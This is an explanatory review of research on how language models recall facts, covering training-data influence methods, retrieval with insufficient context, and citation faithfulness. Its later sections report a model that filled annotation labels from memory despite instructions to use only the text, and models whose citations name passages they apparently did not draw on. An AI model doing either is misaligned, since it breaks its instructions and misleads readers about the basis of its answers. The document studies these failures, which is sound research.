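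They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention, but early attention could be essential without storing those facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention heads in Gemma 2 combine the tokens of a name at its last token. If a model can't combine "Space", "Need" and "le", it can't look up the Space Needle, wherever the facts about it are stored. The difference between model families isn't clear-cut either. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 also depended on early attention in the third test, while one Qwen-based model gave inconsistent results.

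Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a model needs to retrieve a fact. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the state at her name from one layer into all the layers above it and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". This was layer 9 for that prompt, but the average was between layers 4 and 5 in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 and about layer 8 in the 36-layer Qwen3. Most of the processing at the name is therefore unnecessary for the answer.

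They then tested which early layers they could skip. They sent Merkel's representation directly from one layer to a later one and filled the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process her name. Going from the embeddings to layer 5 failed, but going to layer 4 worked, and so did going from there to layer 8. A sequence like this is a minimal path if skipping any more layers would stop the model from answering correctly.

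Across 2,000 prompts per model, most minimal paths had several layers. Among the paths that ended early, 79% of Qwen3's skipped at least one layer, but only 33% of Llama 3.1's did, so the term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen3 better than Llama 3.1. When the researchers allowed paths to end later, they found a different one for 80% of the facts in Llama 3.1 and 83% in Qwen3. These paths were longer and used deeper layers. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path could be joined to the end of the other.

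Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody is interfering with it. The paths may be left over from training. Even so, they make knockout experiments harder to interpret, because a model could keep its answer after losing the layers it normally uses. A model could also guess the answer in the example, since "Angela" and "Merkel" may well suggest German. The prompts came from CounterFact, where Saynova and colleagues had found many possible cues, so some of the paths may lead from a name to a likely nationality instead of to a stored fact about the person.

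### Does a component that matters contain the fact?

Meng and colleagues tried to confirm their account by changing a fact where they thought the model had stored it. Their editing method, ROME, treats part of a middle MLP as an associative memory of keys and values, as in the older theory of storage. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes the MLP's internal state at the last subject token as the key and finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the MLP's weights so that this key produces the new value, with as little effect on other keys as possible. On one set of 10,000 test facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

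Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found that causal tracing barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. If the edits worked by replacing the stored fact, they should have worked best in the layers where tracing found that fact. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, and its edits worked even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

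Part of the reason may be that there was little variation to explain within each layer. ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures and models.

An edit can override the old fact without targeting the weights that store it, if it writes "Paris" strongly enough into the subject's representation before attention extracts the answer. Hochman and colleagues similarly suggest that editing succeeds at a stage the computation has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence that the middle MLPs contained the original fact. Hase and colleagues' result doesn't refute causal tracing, because tracing measures which states carry information during a run,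 not which weights can change the answer when edited.

Even a component that stores an association may not store the one needed for exact fact recall. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes recall as one feature triggering others through the weights, as when "Michael Jordan" activates "basketball player". He points out that these associations can be false and need not be facts about the world, since "bachelor" can also activate "unmarried". If the weights connect "Lindgren" with Sweden because of other people called Lindgren, an MLP could retrieve "Sweden" at the last token of her name without using any information about where she herself was born. Saynova and colleagues found no peak of this kind for heuristic answers, but a common Swedish surname may behave differently from the invented names in their heuristics set.

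People whose names suggest the wrong country would make a better test. When a model correctly answers "Detroit" for Charles Lindbergh, his Swedish-sounding surname can't be the reason. Researchers could trace such answers and compare them with answers about people like Lindgren, whose names match their birthplaces. If both depended on the same layers and positions to the same degree, that would be some evidence that the model had recalled Lindgren's birthplace as well.

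## Training data: how often a fact appears and which documents matter

Whatever a model has stored about Astrid Lindgren came from its training text. Researchers who have that text can count how often a fact appears in it and compare the counts with the model's accuracy. They can also estimate which documents made an answer more probable, and check whether those documents give Lindgren's birthplace or only mention other people with her surname.

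### Frequency and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched 2.1 terabytes of training text for documents relevant to questions from two trivia and search datasets. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" On TriviaQA, one of the datasets, the open model BLOOM (176 billion parameters) correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents in the training text, and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

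The counts are rough because they include documents that don't answer the question. A page about Dante's exile from Florence would count, for example, even if it didn't say where he was born. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% had some related information, and 40% were no help.

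Questions about rare facts might also just be harder. To check this, the researchers gave people the relevant Wikipedia text and had them answer the same kind of question. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which makes that explanation less likely, though the check tested reading rather than memory.

Counting how often a fact appears in training data takes a lot of computing, and outsiders can't do it for models whose training data is private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) therefore used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often the web discusses a subject. Mallen and colleagues gave ten models their test, PopQA, which has 14,000 questions covering 16 relations. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every relation. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for one of the smallest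 models. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19% and a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%.

Questions that asked for a country were the exception. Accuracy on them was high at every level of popularity and showed no upward trend, which Mallen and colleagues attributed to clues in the subjects' names. Flat accuracy is a useful sign of heuristic answers, because accuracy based on stored facts should fall as the facts become rarer, while a name gives the same clue however obscure the subject is. It doesn't show which individual answers were heuristic, since a model could recall the facts about popular subjects and infer the rest.

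### Evidence from retraining

To test whether relevant documents cause correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted all the relevant documents for those questions and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two differed little on questions that had few, which both answered badly.

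This is good evidence that models need documents that mention the subject and the answer together, but weaker evidence that the documents must *state* the fact, because the researchers deleted documents that mentioned both whether or not they stated the fact. They removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. The shorter training may explain some of its drop in accuracy, since it had the most accuracy to lose on questions about common facts.

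### Newer models and rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model could need about a quadrillion parameters to reach good accuracy on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues also expected larger models to improve little on the least popular subjects. Both forecasts now look too pessimistic, since GPT-5 had encoded 91% of the rare Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. The comparison is loose, though, because the extrapolation was about questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and other sites copy Wikipedia so widely that its rare facts may appear in more than that.

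How often a fact appears in training data still matters. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review the research and conclude that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall in many languages, and that the link appears early in training and grows stronger. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model's developers report that a smaller model with a search tool easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. The smaller model's correct answers showed that the information was online, so the developers investigated whether their training text lacked the relevant pages or the larger model had failed to learn from them. They then treated factual web pages as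 a separate part of the training text.

Researchers have also improved how they count a fact's appearances in training data. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trains models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and measures recall as a function of how many times each fact has appeared in training, so it doesn't need to specify when a model "learned" the fact. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a version of English Wikipedia with 7.3 million labelled mentions of people and things, including many that don't use the name. Researchers can use it to find every training step that included a mention of Lindgren, even where the text refers to her as "she".

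### Influence and support

Counting gives every relevant document the same weight. Training-data attribution instead estimates how much a particular training example changed the probability of an answer. Most methods for large models do this with gradients. The gradient for a text is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, and each number gives the rate at which the loss on that text would rise if the weight increased. Training on a document d moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction that lowers the loss on d. The loss on an answer a then changes by about

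change in loss on a ≈ −η × (gradient for a · gradient for d)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose a model had only two weights, with gradients of (2, −1) for the answer and (3, 1) for the document (invented figures). The product is 6 − 1 = 5. With η = 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.05, which would raise a probability of 0.20 to about 0.21.

A document that raises the probability of an answer in this way *influences* it, and a document that states or implies the answer *supports* it. A biography of Lindgren could do both. A page about a plumber called Lindgren in Malmö could influence the answer "Sweden" without supporting it. The thousandth biography of the writer would support the answer but might have almost no influence if the model had already learned the fact from the others. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty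 and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for influence "contributive" attribution and the search for support "corroborative" attribution.

Text that supports an answer is easier to find than text that influenced it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches open training data for passages matching a model's output word for word, and often links to the original web page. A reader can check the fact against that page, which grounds the answer in a traceable source. But a match doesn't show that the passage influenced the answer, and a short match such as "was born in Sweden" may come from a page about someone else.

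### Removing the documents that state a fact

Researchers need to know which documents a model learned a fact from to judge an attribution method. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark for finding those documents, a task they named fact tracing. They looked for facts that a pre-trained model hadn't learned, then fine-tuned it on sentences that stated them. They assumed that the model had learned each fact from the sentences that stated it, so a good method should rank them near the top.

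The attribution methods did worse on real facts than BM25, an ordinary search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, without using the model. They were much more competitive on invented facts, particularly when the wording varied. *DATE-LM* (2025) later reported that attribution methods beat BM25 after the researchers corrupted the facts consistently, so that shared words no longer identified the right documents.

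Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, questioned the assumption behind the benchmark. Their own attribution method, TRAK, also ranked the fact-stating texts lower than BM25 did. So they took 50 questions that a fine-tuned model with 300 million parameters answered correctly, removed some of the training texts and fine-tuned the model again. These were the results, averaged over eight models:

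| Texts removed before fine-tuning | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those with the highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Those that state the facts, according to the benchmark | 12% |
| Those most similar to the questions, according to BM25 | 10% |

The model evidently didn't need the fact-stating texts for most of its correct answers. Park and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's labels may have missed some texts that state the facts. The model may also have combined two facts, for instance that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or it may have picked up a pattern of language. In their hypothetical example, a model could learn from the sentence "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" to call someone from Korea "Korean". That answer would be correct, but the same pattern would give a wrong answer for someone from the Netherlands.

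Alternatively, the model may have encoded many of these facts in pre-training, before it saw any of the benchmark's texts, and fine-tuning may have mainly taught it how to produce them. Almost any text with the right kind of sentence might be enough to teach that. Akyürek and colleagues had warned of a related problem they call saturation. If a model already comes close to giving the right answer, fine-tuning changes little, and an attribution method has little to detect.

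### TrackStar: searching a whole training corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the problem of unknown earlier training by tracing facts through pre-training itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through the English part of C4 (160 billion tokens in 365 million passages). They searched all of these passages for the ones with the most influence on 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

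The method, TrackStar, compares the gradient for each passage with the gradient for each correct answer, after several corrections. It divides every number in a gradient by the typical size for that weight, so that a few weights don't dominate. It compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 with a random projection, which roughly preserves the comparison. It shrinks the components that all the prompts share, such as those from the phrase "is located in the following country". Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages would often rank highest. The compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

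Training a new model without each passage would have cost far too much, so Chang and colleagues tested influence in the other direction. They took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They call this a "tail-patch". To test for support, they had a language model judge whether each passage stated the fact. (A check by hand found errors in 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.) Besides BM25, they compared TrackStar with Gecko, a search method that matches texts by meaning:

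| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability per passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had over two and a half times as much influence on the model's answer. A second search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences gave a similar result. One extra training step on a sentence labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by an average of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for a sentence in TrackStar's top ten.

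The test favours TrackStar because gradients directly predict the effect of one more training step. The test also measures what a passage would add now, which can differ from what it contributed during training. The results are consistent with this. The fact-stating sentences added less than half as much as TrackStar's choices for facts the model already got right (0.32 points against 0.69), but over three-quarters as much for facts it got wrong (1.10 against 1.42). Biographies of Lindgren may have taught a model her birthplace early on and show little influence at the end because the model has nothing left to learn from them. Matlin and colleagues make the same general point, that the course of training holds information the final model no longer shows.

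TrackStar ranked passages that state the fact as more influential in larger models (the smallest had 154 million parameters) and after longer training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on such passages. Even in the largest model, though, many influential passages did not state the fact. For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of the subject's or the answer's name. For rarer facts, partial matches were more common.

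### What the other influential documents supply

Some influential training passages give the model an expectation about a name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The most influential passage was a biography of another Alemayehu, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The next was a comment thanking someone for posting a song, with "Addis Ababa" and the name Alemayehu Eshete in the title. Neither passage mentions Shumye. For "Lars Johansson speaks the following language", the most influential passage for the answer "Swedish" was a family-history entry about a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849. If an answer is based entirely on passages like these, it comes from a heuristic and is not grounded in a stored fact.

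Other passages show what kind of answer a relation calls for. The top passage for "Disneyland is named after" says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. A model needs to learn that "is named after" often calls for a person, both to recall the exact fact and to guess, so such a passage isn't evidence that the model guessed. But the Gerlaw passage could also teach the model to take the answer from the name itself, which would give "Disney" without any stored fact about the park.

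A third kind contains other facts about the same subject. Asked for the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the model correctly said Dutch, and the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam to a family from the Netherlands. An answer inferred from this isn't exact fact recall, but it depends on information about the man himself, which is a better basis than his name. (His name would have been enough too, of course.)

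Some of the passages are noise. The most influential one for Cadillac's origin in Detroit advertises a podcast about comics and nostalgia. The list of passages for a single answer therefore explains that answer poorly. A list full of passages about other people called Lindgren also wouldn't prove that the model had guessed, since the biographies could have dropped off the list through saturation.

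Searching the training text for support can settle some of these cases. If nothing in it states or implies where Shumye died, the model can't have recalled the place. Finding support doesn't show that the model recalled the answer, because a model can fail to learn a fact that its training text states. BM25 found supporting Wikipedia sentences about as easily for the facts the model got wrong as for those it got right.

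Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 of the model's wrong answers. Only 7.1% of the influential passages stated the model's answer, and many of those showed that the answer was correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, which counted as wrong because the dataset lists him as a comedian. Far more of the passages were partial matches, which suggests that the model was guessing. The 7.1% figure alone is weak evidence of guessing, since web pages seldom state any particular false answer.

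### Approximate scores and closed data

Influence scores are estimates, and methods that work well in a small test can fail in a large one. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on about 300 candidate sentences for each fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but on all 19.6 million sentences it was 0.001. Matlin and colleagues add that the scores of single documents don't sum to the effect of removing them as a group, and that an estimate for giving a document more weight doesn't apply to deleting it. Retraining checks the estimates directly, but it takes a lot of computation even for modest models. It took about 5,700 hours of GPU time for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

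Searches for supporting text in the training data can also miss it, because texts often state facts indirectly. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. A search for passages that mention both Obama and Hawaii could miss that sentence and make the model's answer wrongly appear to have no basis.

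Outsiders can estimate how common a fact is in a commercial model's private training text, because public collections resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in five collections, and the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A private collection drawn from the same web is probably similar. Outsiders can't calculate how much each passage influenced the model's answers, because that requires both the model's weights and the passages it trained on, so only OpenAI could run TrackStar on GPT-5.

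## Correct answers that the supplied documents do not support

The documents in a prompt are much easier to check than a training corpus because they are short enough to read. If a chatbot is given five retrieved passages and answers "Sweden" when asked where Lindgren was born, a reader can check whether any passage gives the birthplace. If none does, the model must have recalled the answer, inferred it or guessed. Even when a passage does give the birthplace, the model may still have recalled it from its parameters.

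### Judging whether the documents are enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines how often models answer correctly from inadequate documents. It calls a context sufficient if the information in it makes some answer to the question plausible. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a passage that gives the wrong birthplace still counts as sufficient. However, the text must leave no gaps. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, but it becomes so if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

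The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, gave the same label for 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the known answer appeared in the passages gave the right label for 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to label three larger datasets: FreshQA, whose answers can change over time, and HotpotQA and Musique, many of whose questions require several facts. Gemini labelled the context insufficient for 23% of the FreshQA questions and more than half of the Musique ones.

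On questions with insufficient context, the three strongest models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024) were still right 35–62% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. (A table in the appendix gives 33–61%.) Joren and colleagues read through such answers and found eight explanations, but they don't say how common each one is:

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Yes/no question | "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" A guess has a 50% chance. |
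| Few possible answers | Which of two named bands has more members? |
| Missing link that the model infers | The passages say who voiced Mickey Mouse, but not that the video game in the question belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. |
| Missing fact that the model supplies | The passages list the actresses in a film, but not the role that one of them played in a sitcom. |
| Too many steps for the rater | Counting the cyclists who won three races in one year means comparing several lists. |
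| Ambiguous question | The question asks for the spouse of "a cast member", and the model picks the intended one. |
| Rating error | Gemini wrongly called the context insufficient, or the grader wrongly called the answer correct. |
| Answer known without documents | The model also answers correctly when asked the closed-book question. |

Errors in rating the contexts probably account for little of the total. The published accuracy figures imply that about 4 of the 53 contexts Gemini rated insufficient in the hand-labelled set were sufficient, though Gemini may have made more mistakes on the longer chains of facts in Musique.

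It is harder to say how much memory contributes. Joren and colleagues believe that closed-book knowledge "mostly explains" the correct answers, but when they removed the questions each model could answer without documents, the models still gave many correct answers. Both can be true if the documents help models recall facts. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a model that could not name the tenth king of Nepal named him after reading a list of the first nine. A list of actresses might help a model recall a sitcom role in the same way.

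The closed-book filter also misses facts that a model has stored but doesn't state without documents. On FreshQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, perhaps because the answers change over time. When it had documents that were insufficient to answer the question, it answered 41% of the questions correctly. The filter would remove none of these correct answers, no matter how many of the facts the model had stored, because it gave no correct closed-book answers.

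The 35–62% range also depends heavily on the questions. In the hand-labelled set, which Joren and colleagues made deliberately difficult, five models correctly answered only 8–23% of the questions that had insufficient context. HotpotQA has more yes/no questions and more facts that models have already learned, and GPT-4o answered 48% of its questions correctly without any documents. There is no reason to expect a single rate to hold for deployed systems, because some users ask about capitals and others about last week's news.

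### Labelling a text that gives no answer

Researchers who use models to label texts often don't want them to fill gaps from memory, because the labels are meant to record what each text says. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna would keep to the text when told to.

In the main test, the models read a short text about a named person, such as someone who "recently joined a community choir and has been practising every evening". They had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender. The instructions were to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to choose "cannot determine". The text gave none of these details, so "cannot determine" was the only valid label for all four.

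Some of the names belonged to 995 public figures with very popular Wikipedia pages. Wang and Song matched each of them with up to four control names. One shared the figure's first name, another shared the surname, and a third differed from the full name by a single edit. The fourth was an invented name that suggested the same region and gender. Each figure's name and its controls appeared in identical texts, so the researchers could calculate

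shortcut rate = share of remembered labels with the famous name − share with the invented name

where a remembered label is one that is true of the public figure. If a model guessed "entertainment" for everyone who joined a choir, the two shares would be equal and the rate would be zero. A first round of prompts had confirmed that the models recognised 93–99% of the public figures. They also claimed to recognise 5–20% of the invented names, which is a good reason to have controls.

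Claude and Gemini had a shortcut rate of zero for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were 17.0 percentage points for occupation, 14.9 for age and 6.8 for country, and it never gave a remembered label to an invented name. Given a text in which Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, it chose "entertainment" and wrote in its reasoning that she "is identified as an entertainer", although the text did not identify her as one.

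Luna gave a specific occupation, age or country for a famous name 359 times, and 354 of these labels were true of the public figure. The correct labels were grounded in stored facts, but not in the supplied text. Checking all 359 against an encyclopedia would have caught only the five false ones.

The controls make it unlikely that Luna was using surface cues for these three labels. Names that shared only a first name or surname with the public figure never produced a remembered label, and names that differed by one edit did so about 1% of the time. The rate for occupation was about 31 points for people who had received steady attention on Wikipedia over the year, but only 7 for those whose page views had spiked in a single month. People who get steady attention may also be mentioned more in the training text, though Wang and Song didn't test this. However, all three models sometimes inferred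 gender from the first name, whether the name was famous or invented, although the instructions ruled this out.

The models chose the remembered label only when the text omitted the relevant details, never when it stated details that contradicted the public figure's real ones.

### Incentives, ratings and safeguards

One extra sentence in the instructions could make Luna rely on memory much more. Wang and Song tried a request to work fast, a warning that they would remove annotators with low accuracy, and a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". These were Luna's shortcut rates, in percentage points:

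| Label | Standard instructions | Speed | Warning about accuracy | Bonus for specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The bonus directly rewards unsupported labels, much like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise for giving no credit to "I don't know". The warning's effect is more worrying because a researcher might well add it to get more careful work. It requires accuracy without specifying that this means fidelity to the text, and about 98% of the labels that Luna supplied under the warning were true. Each of the three sentences had little effect on Claude and Gemini.

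A famous name can also influence a model without making it give a remembered label. In another part of the study, the models rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. When a note mentioned only hobbies, giving the applicant a public figure's name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from 1.08. Luna's rose by 0.22, but that result did not hold up statistically when Wang and Song checked it on figures they had set aside for confirmation. Claude gave a 5 to almost every applicant with a sparse note. Gemini had a perfect score on the labelling test, so that test evidently doesn't detect every effect of memory.

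Reminding Luna that the person might merely share a name with someone famous reduced its shortcut rates to zero, and so did replacing the name with a placeholder. However, the reminder also made Luna label gender less often even when pronouns in the text indicated it, and its accuracy on those texts fell from 86% to 78%. The placeholder raised this accuracy to 100%, but it can't be used for questions that depend on the name, such as where Astrid Lindgren was born.

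A text that mentions "Sheryl Crow" with no other details arguably does imply an occupation, since a reader may reasonably take her to be the singer. Wang and Song reply in effect that many people share names with celebrities, and a dataset of what texts state shouldn't depend on whom the annotator has heard of. That seems right for their purpose, and Claude and Gemini show that a model can follow the stricter rule. But Luna's labels were unsupported under a particular set of instructions, which is a milder fault than inventing facts.

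Wang and Song used short artificial texts, very famous people and one response per prompt. The rates also come from a task that forbade the use of memory, so they don't measure how often the same models draw on memory when a user simply asks a question and a search program supplies passages.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

Systems that answer from documents often cite them, but a citation may not show where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and the search program returns two documents. The first says that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and the second says that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin".

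A citation of the first document is correct because the document supports the answer. It is also faithful if the model used the document to produce the answer. If the model answered from parametric memory and then looked for a document that supported the answer, the same citation is correct but post-rationalised. The reader sees the same answer and link in both cases. If the model instead cites the second document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both post-rationalised and incorrect.

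Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The causal condition is hard to test when the model has already stored the fact. Deleting the first document and asking again may not show whether the model originally used it, because the model would probably still answer "Berlin" from memory.

They suggest some indirect tests. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change either the answer or how the model arrives at it. Adding irrelevant material that doesn't change the answer should leave the citation where it is. Their experiment used the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited a document for, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to another document.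 The model then cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

### Planting four words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated this experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model received a question with five passages and had to end each sentence of its answer with exactly one citation. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that contains this fact.

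The researchers then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from the model's sentence to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. They left passage 1 in place and ran the model again with the same prompt. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

They did this for up to 500 questions from each of four datasets. Each time, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and inserted them into a passage that the model had not cited for that claim. A simple program then found the matching sentence in the new answer and checked its citation. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of the claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the rate for the first three datasets, which draw on Wikipedia, as one in seven, but pooling their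 counts gives 13%, closer to one in eight. They can't say why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers.

The control runs the same test without the planted words:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage with the planted words) − P(cites it without them)

In the main test, removing the four words restores the original prompt. The software always picked the most probable token, so the model would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. The control rate is therefore zero, and the planted words account for the whole 14.0%.

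The control matters more when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Planting them there made citations of the passage less common, if anything. The new answer cites the passage somewhere 79–90% of the time, which looks alarming on its own, but the rate is 100% without the planted words because the researchers selected passages that the answer cited.

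### Training on correct answers

Developers now train some search agents with reinforcement learning that rewards them for a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, all trained from the same Qwen model, to see whether this also improved their citations. The table gives the share of citations that moved to the altered passage:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
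|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did significantly better than the original model on any dataset. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search scored three points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

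This isn't surprising, because the reward depends on the answer and citing the wrong passage doesn't reduce it. The setting was also unfamiliar. The agents had learned to run their own searches over several steps, but here they all received the same five passages, so that differences in searching wouldn't affect the comparison. Search-R1 declined to answer about half of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. An agent that chose its own passages might cite them differently.

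Rewarding support instead of correctness has its own drawback. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when the passages supported the sentences in its long-form answers. The model learned to copy from the passages and to write much less.

### Does a moved citation show that the passage went unused?

The Ledger example doesn't establish either of Khan and Bhuyan's claims, that the model "knew the answer" and that four words made it cite a source it did not use. They didn't ask the model the question without the passages, so it may not have stored who played the Joker. It may have read Ledger's name in passage 1 on both runs and then chosen a citation by looking for matching words. In that case the answer would be grounded in the supplied text, and only the citation on the second run would be wrong.

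The second run also can't show what happened in the first, because the prompt has changed and the planted words might have altered which source the model used for its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this doesn't happen in their own test, and that checking would require examining the model's internal states.

The planted words can also count as evidence. The cartoon summary is about the Joker, and after the change it ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". A model told to answer only from the passages could read this as a clumsy statement that Ledger plays the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model citing the altered passage might sometimes be following the prompt, but they didn't check by hand how often this happened. Some planted phrases will come closer to stating the fact than others. The words always went at the end of a passage, which may also have made models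 more likely to cite it.

An unchanged citation does not prove that the model used the cited article. The model may have answered from memory and cited the Ledger article because it matched the answer best, and the planted words may not have outweighed that match. The true share of post-rationalised citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

The test supports the more limited conclusion that this model often chooses citations by matching words, so its citations are weak evidence of where its answers came from. Whether the same is true of current commercial systems is an open question, because Khan and Bhuyan tested only a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 and agents trained from it, and Command R+ is also from 2024. A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited passage, since an answer that changes with the passage must depend on it. Experiments with documents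 that contradict a model's memory do this.

### Sources that exist and sources that support the claim

To confirm a fact, a reader needs a working link to a source that supports the answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the reference was accurate, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

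HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by further questions from another language model. The instructions require models to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, an automatic judge splits the answers into single claims and finds the cited sources. It reads the relevant parts of their full text, including PDFs, because search snippets would often be too short to show whether a source supports a detail. Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two human reviewers on more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with the reviewers 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% on whether it supported the claim.

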